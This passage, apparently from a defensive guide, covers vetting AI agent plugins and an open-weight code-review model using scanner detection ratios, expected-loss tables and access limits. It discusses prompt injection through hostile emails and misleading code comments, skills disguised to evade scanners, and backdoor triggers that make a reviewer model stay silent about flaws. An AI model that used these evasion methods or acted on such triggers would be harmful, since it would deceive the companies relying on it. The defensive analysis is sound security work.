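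Ji and colleagues' sandbox detector still caught 84% of the disguised skills. If its 2% false positive rate also held for these plugins, a plugin that passed would carry a risk of about 0.2%. But nobody had designed those skills to recognise the sandbox.

Even a small risk per plugin adds up when a company installs many. If each plugin has a 0.2% chance of being malicious, a company that installs 50 has about a 10% chance of installing at least one malicious plugin. At 0.9% each, the chance is about 36%.

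### Why a second scanner may add little

If a plugin passes both Cisco's scanner and the combined system, multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. This means that a malicious plugin that fools one check is no more likely than any other malicious plugin to fool the other, and that a harmless plugin that one check wrongly flags is no more likely than any other harmless plugin to be flagged by the other. Under those conditions, the combined ratio would be about 31, which would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.03%.

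The correct calculation is

combined ratio = P(both pass, if safe) ÷ P(both pass, if unsafe)

Seven malicious skills got past Cisco's scanner and 12 got past the combined system. The published totals do not show how many got past both. If all seven were among the 12, then 8.75% of malicious skills would pass both checks. At most 45% of harmless skills could pass both, because only 45% passed Cisco's scanner. The combined ratio would then be at most 5.1, and the second check would have added nothing to the first.

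Similar scanners are likely to share mistakes because they look for similar patterns in the same files. Ji and colleagues found that almost all of the nine scanners they reviewed skipped certain folders or kinds of file, often the same ones. One method of hiding the harmful part of a skill got past each of eight scanners more than 90% of the time. Even if two of these scanners erred independently, about 81% of malicious skills hidden this way would pass both, so a safe skill would be at most about 1.2 times as likely to pass both as a malicious one.

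Adding a weak check can also make a good one worse. Truong-Le and colleagues turned on the optional language model feature in Cisco's scanner, using a small model. The scanner then caught fewer malicious skills (68 instead of 73) and flagged more harmless ones (40 instead of 33), so its ratio fell from 5.1 to 2.2. The researchers also changed how they turned the scanner's findings into a verdict, so the model may not have caused the whole decline.

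Different kinds of checks are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. When Truong-Le and colleagues added static findings to the runtime evidence, their system caught five of the 17 malicious skills it had missed, without missing any it had caught before. But it still flagged the same five harmless skills. The errors from two kinds of evidence can therefore be fairly independent for malicious skills but not for harmless ones, especially if the same language model interprets both.

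A buyer considering a second check should ask how many malicious skills it catches among those that passed the first. If nobody has measured this, relying on the better of the two ratios is safer than multiplying them.

### Deciding on the email plugin

The buyer's four claims about version 2.4.1 of the email plugin need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence to require | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
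| A malicious email cannot make the agent pass messages to an outsider | At least 300 varied hostile emails, tested with the buyer's own model | Whether an attacker can think of a better trick |
| The local scripts send mail and passwords only to the vendor's server | A scan, a sandbox run with marked messages and a recorded hash | Whether the scripts contain code that waits for conditions nobody tested |
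| Nobody reads a message on the server after 24 hours | A Type II SOC 2 report that covers the server, and a contract that covers January to June | What happens on the server between audits |
| The plugin never permanently deletes a message without asking | A mail account setting that blocks deletion | Very little |

The evidence for the last claim is the strongest because it does not depend on how the plugin behaves. If the mail service blocks all deletions by the plugin, the buyer does not need to know whether the plugin would attempt one. The original version of this claim allowed deletion, so the buyer loses a feature, but probably not an important one for a plugin that drafts replies.

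The same approach can reduce the damage from a malicious plugin. Suppose such a plugin would cost the company $2 million if it could read every mailbox, but $100,000 if it could read only the shared mailbox for customer enquiries. The expected loss is the risk multiplied by the damage:

| Option | If the risk after the first check is 0.2% | If the supplier has beaten every check and the risk is 0.9% |
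|---|---|---|
| Access to every mailbox, no further checks | $4,000 | $18,000 |
| Access to every mailbox, plus an independent check with a ratio of 6 | About $670 | $18,000 |
| Access to the shared mailbox only | $200 | $900 |

Limiting access is better in both cases, and the difference is largest when the supplier has fooled the checks. It is usually more useful than further evidence when the plugin can do its job without the extra access and the buyer's own systems enforce the limit. If only the plugin enforces the limit, the buyer is again relying on the supplier's self-attestation.

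Some plugins cannot work with less access. A tool that searches all of a company's email for a lawsuit, for example, needs every mailbox. For such a tool, the extra check would reduce the expected loss by about $3,300. This would not justify a $10,000 audit for one company, but it would easily justify one paid for by a store with 100 similar customers.

For the ordinary email plugin, the buyer could reasonably approve version 2.4.1 for the shared mailbox, with permission to read messages and save drafts. A person would send the drafts, and the agent would have no web browser while it handled email. If the vendor has no suitable SOC 2 report, the buyer could still use the plugin for customer enquiries that contain nothing confidential.

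The buyer should refuse the plugin if its scripts contact an undeclared address, if it directs the agent to follow instructions from a web page that the vendor can change, or if the vendor will not identify the other companies that receive messages. Each of these leaves the buyer unable to check an important claim, though none proves malice. The buyer should also refuse if the plugin requires access to every mailbox for a job that needs only one.

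The approval should lapse after 90 days, or earlier if the plugin's files, the plugin's permissions or the agent's model change. Giving the agent a new tool, such as a web browser, should also trigger a recheck. The buyer does not have to repeat every check each time. For example, a changed script needs a new scan and sandbox run, but does not affect the SOC 2 report.

### Deciding on a model for code review

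Suppose a software company wants to download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers to review employees' code changes. The supplier reports excellent scores on public coding tests. Those scores are weak evidence, so the company writes its own claims:

| Claim | Available evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model will not run the supplier's code | The weights are in the safetensors format and need no custom Python files | Whether the loading software has a bug |
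| The model will not send the company's code to anyone | The server has no internet access | Whether the company has set up its network correctly |
| The model misses no more than 15% of security flaws like the company's past ones | A test on 150 old code changes with known flaws | How it handles new kinds of flaw |
| A comment in the code cannot persuade the model to ignore a flaw | The same changes with misleading comments added | Whether an attacker can write a more persuasive comment |
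| No hidden trigger makes the model ignore a flaw | A trigger scan and varied tests | Most of the question |

The company can settle the first two claims mainly through its own choices. For the third, the company's old code changes make a good test if they have never been public, since the model is then unlikely to have seen them. Suppose the model misses 15 of the 150 flaws, or 10%. The true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, so the test does not quite establish the claim. The test also uses only flaws that somebody eventually found, which may be easier to detect than the ones still in the code.

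The best available evidence about the hidden trigger is a scan such as Microsoft's. A clean model was about 8 times as likely to pass that scan as one with a simple backdoor. If 1 in 1,000 comparable models had a backdoor, a pass would reduce the risk to about 1 in 8,000. But that ratio comes from backdoors that made a model produce a fixed piece of text. It could be much lower for a backdoor that only makes a code reviewer not report one flaw.

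The danger of a hidden trigger depends on what the model is allowed to do. If the model can approve code changes without a person, an attacker who knows the trigger can get any change into the company's product, and no test the company can run would make that risk easy to accept. If the model can only write comments, a human reviewer still has to approve the change, so a model that fails to flag a bad change leaves the company with roughly the protection it had before adopting the model.

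The model may leave the company slightly worse off, because people who expect help tend to read less carefully. Suppose reviewers missed 10% of flaws before they relied on the model and miss 20% now. The model must catch more than half of the flaws they miss for the company to come out ahead. If an attacker uses a trigger to keep the model silent, the attacker's chance of getting a flaw past the reviewers doubles. The company can measure this effect by planting harmless test flaws in code changes and comparing how many reviewers miss on teams with and without the model.

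The company could sensibly let the model read code and write comments, without internet access, passwords or the power to approve anything. Human approval and the company's existing code scanners would stay in place. With these limits, the company can use the model without first proving that it has no backdoor, which nobody could do.

The company should refuse the model if it comes only as a pickle file, needs the supplier's own Python code, or has a download hash that does not match the one the supplier published. It should stop using the model if teams using it miss more of the planted flaws than teams working without it. It should not let the model approve changes to the payment system by itself, however good the model's test results are.

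New weights, further training, a change to the model's instructions, or a better method for finding backdoors should each trigger a new round of tests.

If the company uses the model for a new purpose, it needs to decide again how much evidence to require, even if the model stays the same. If managers started using the model's comments to evaluate programmers' performance, the system would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. The company could then have to take on the provider's duties from December 2027, including the self-assessment. It would also need evidence that the model treats employees fairly, which none of its code review tests provide.
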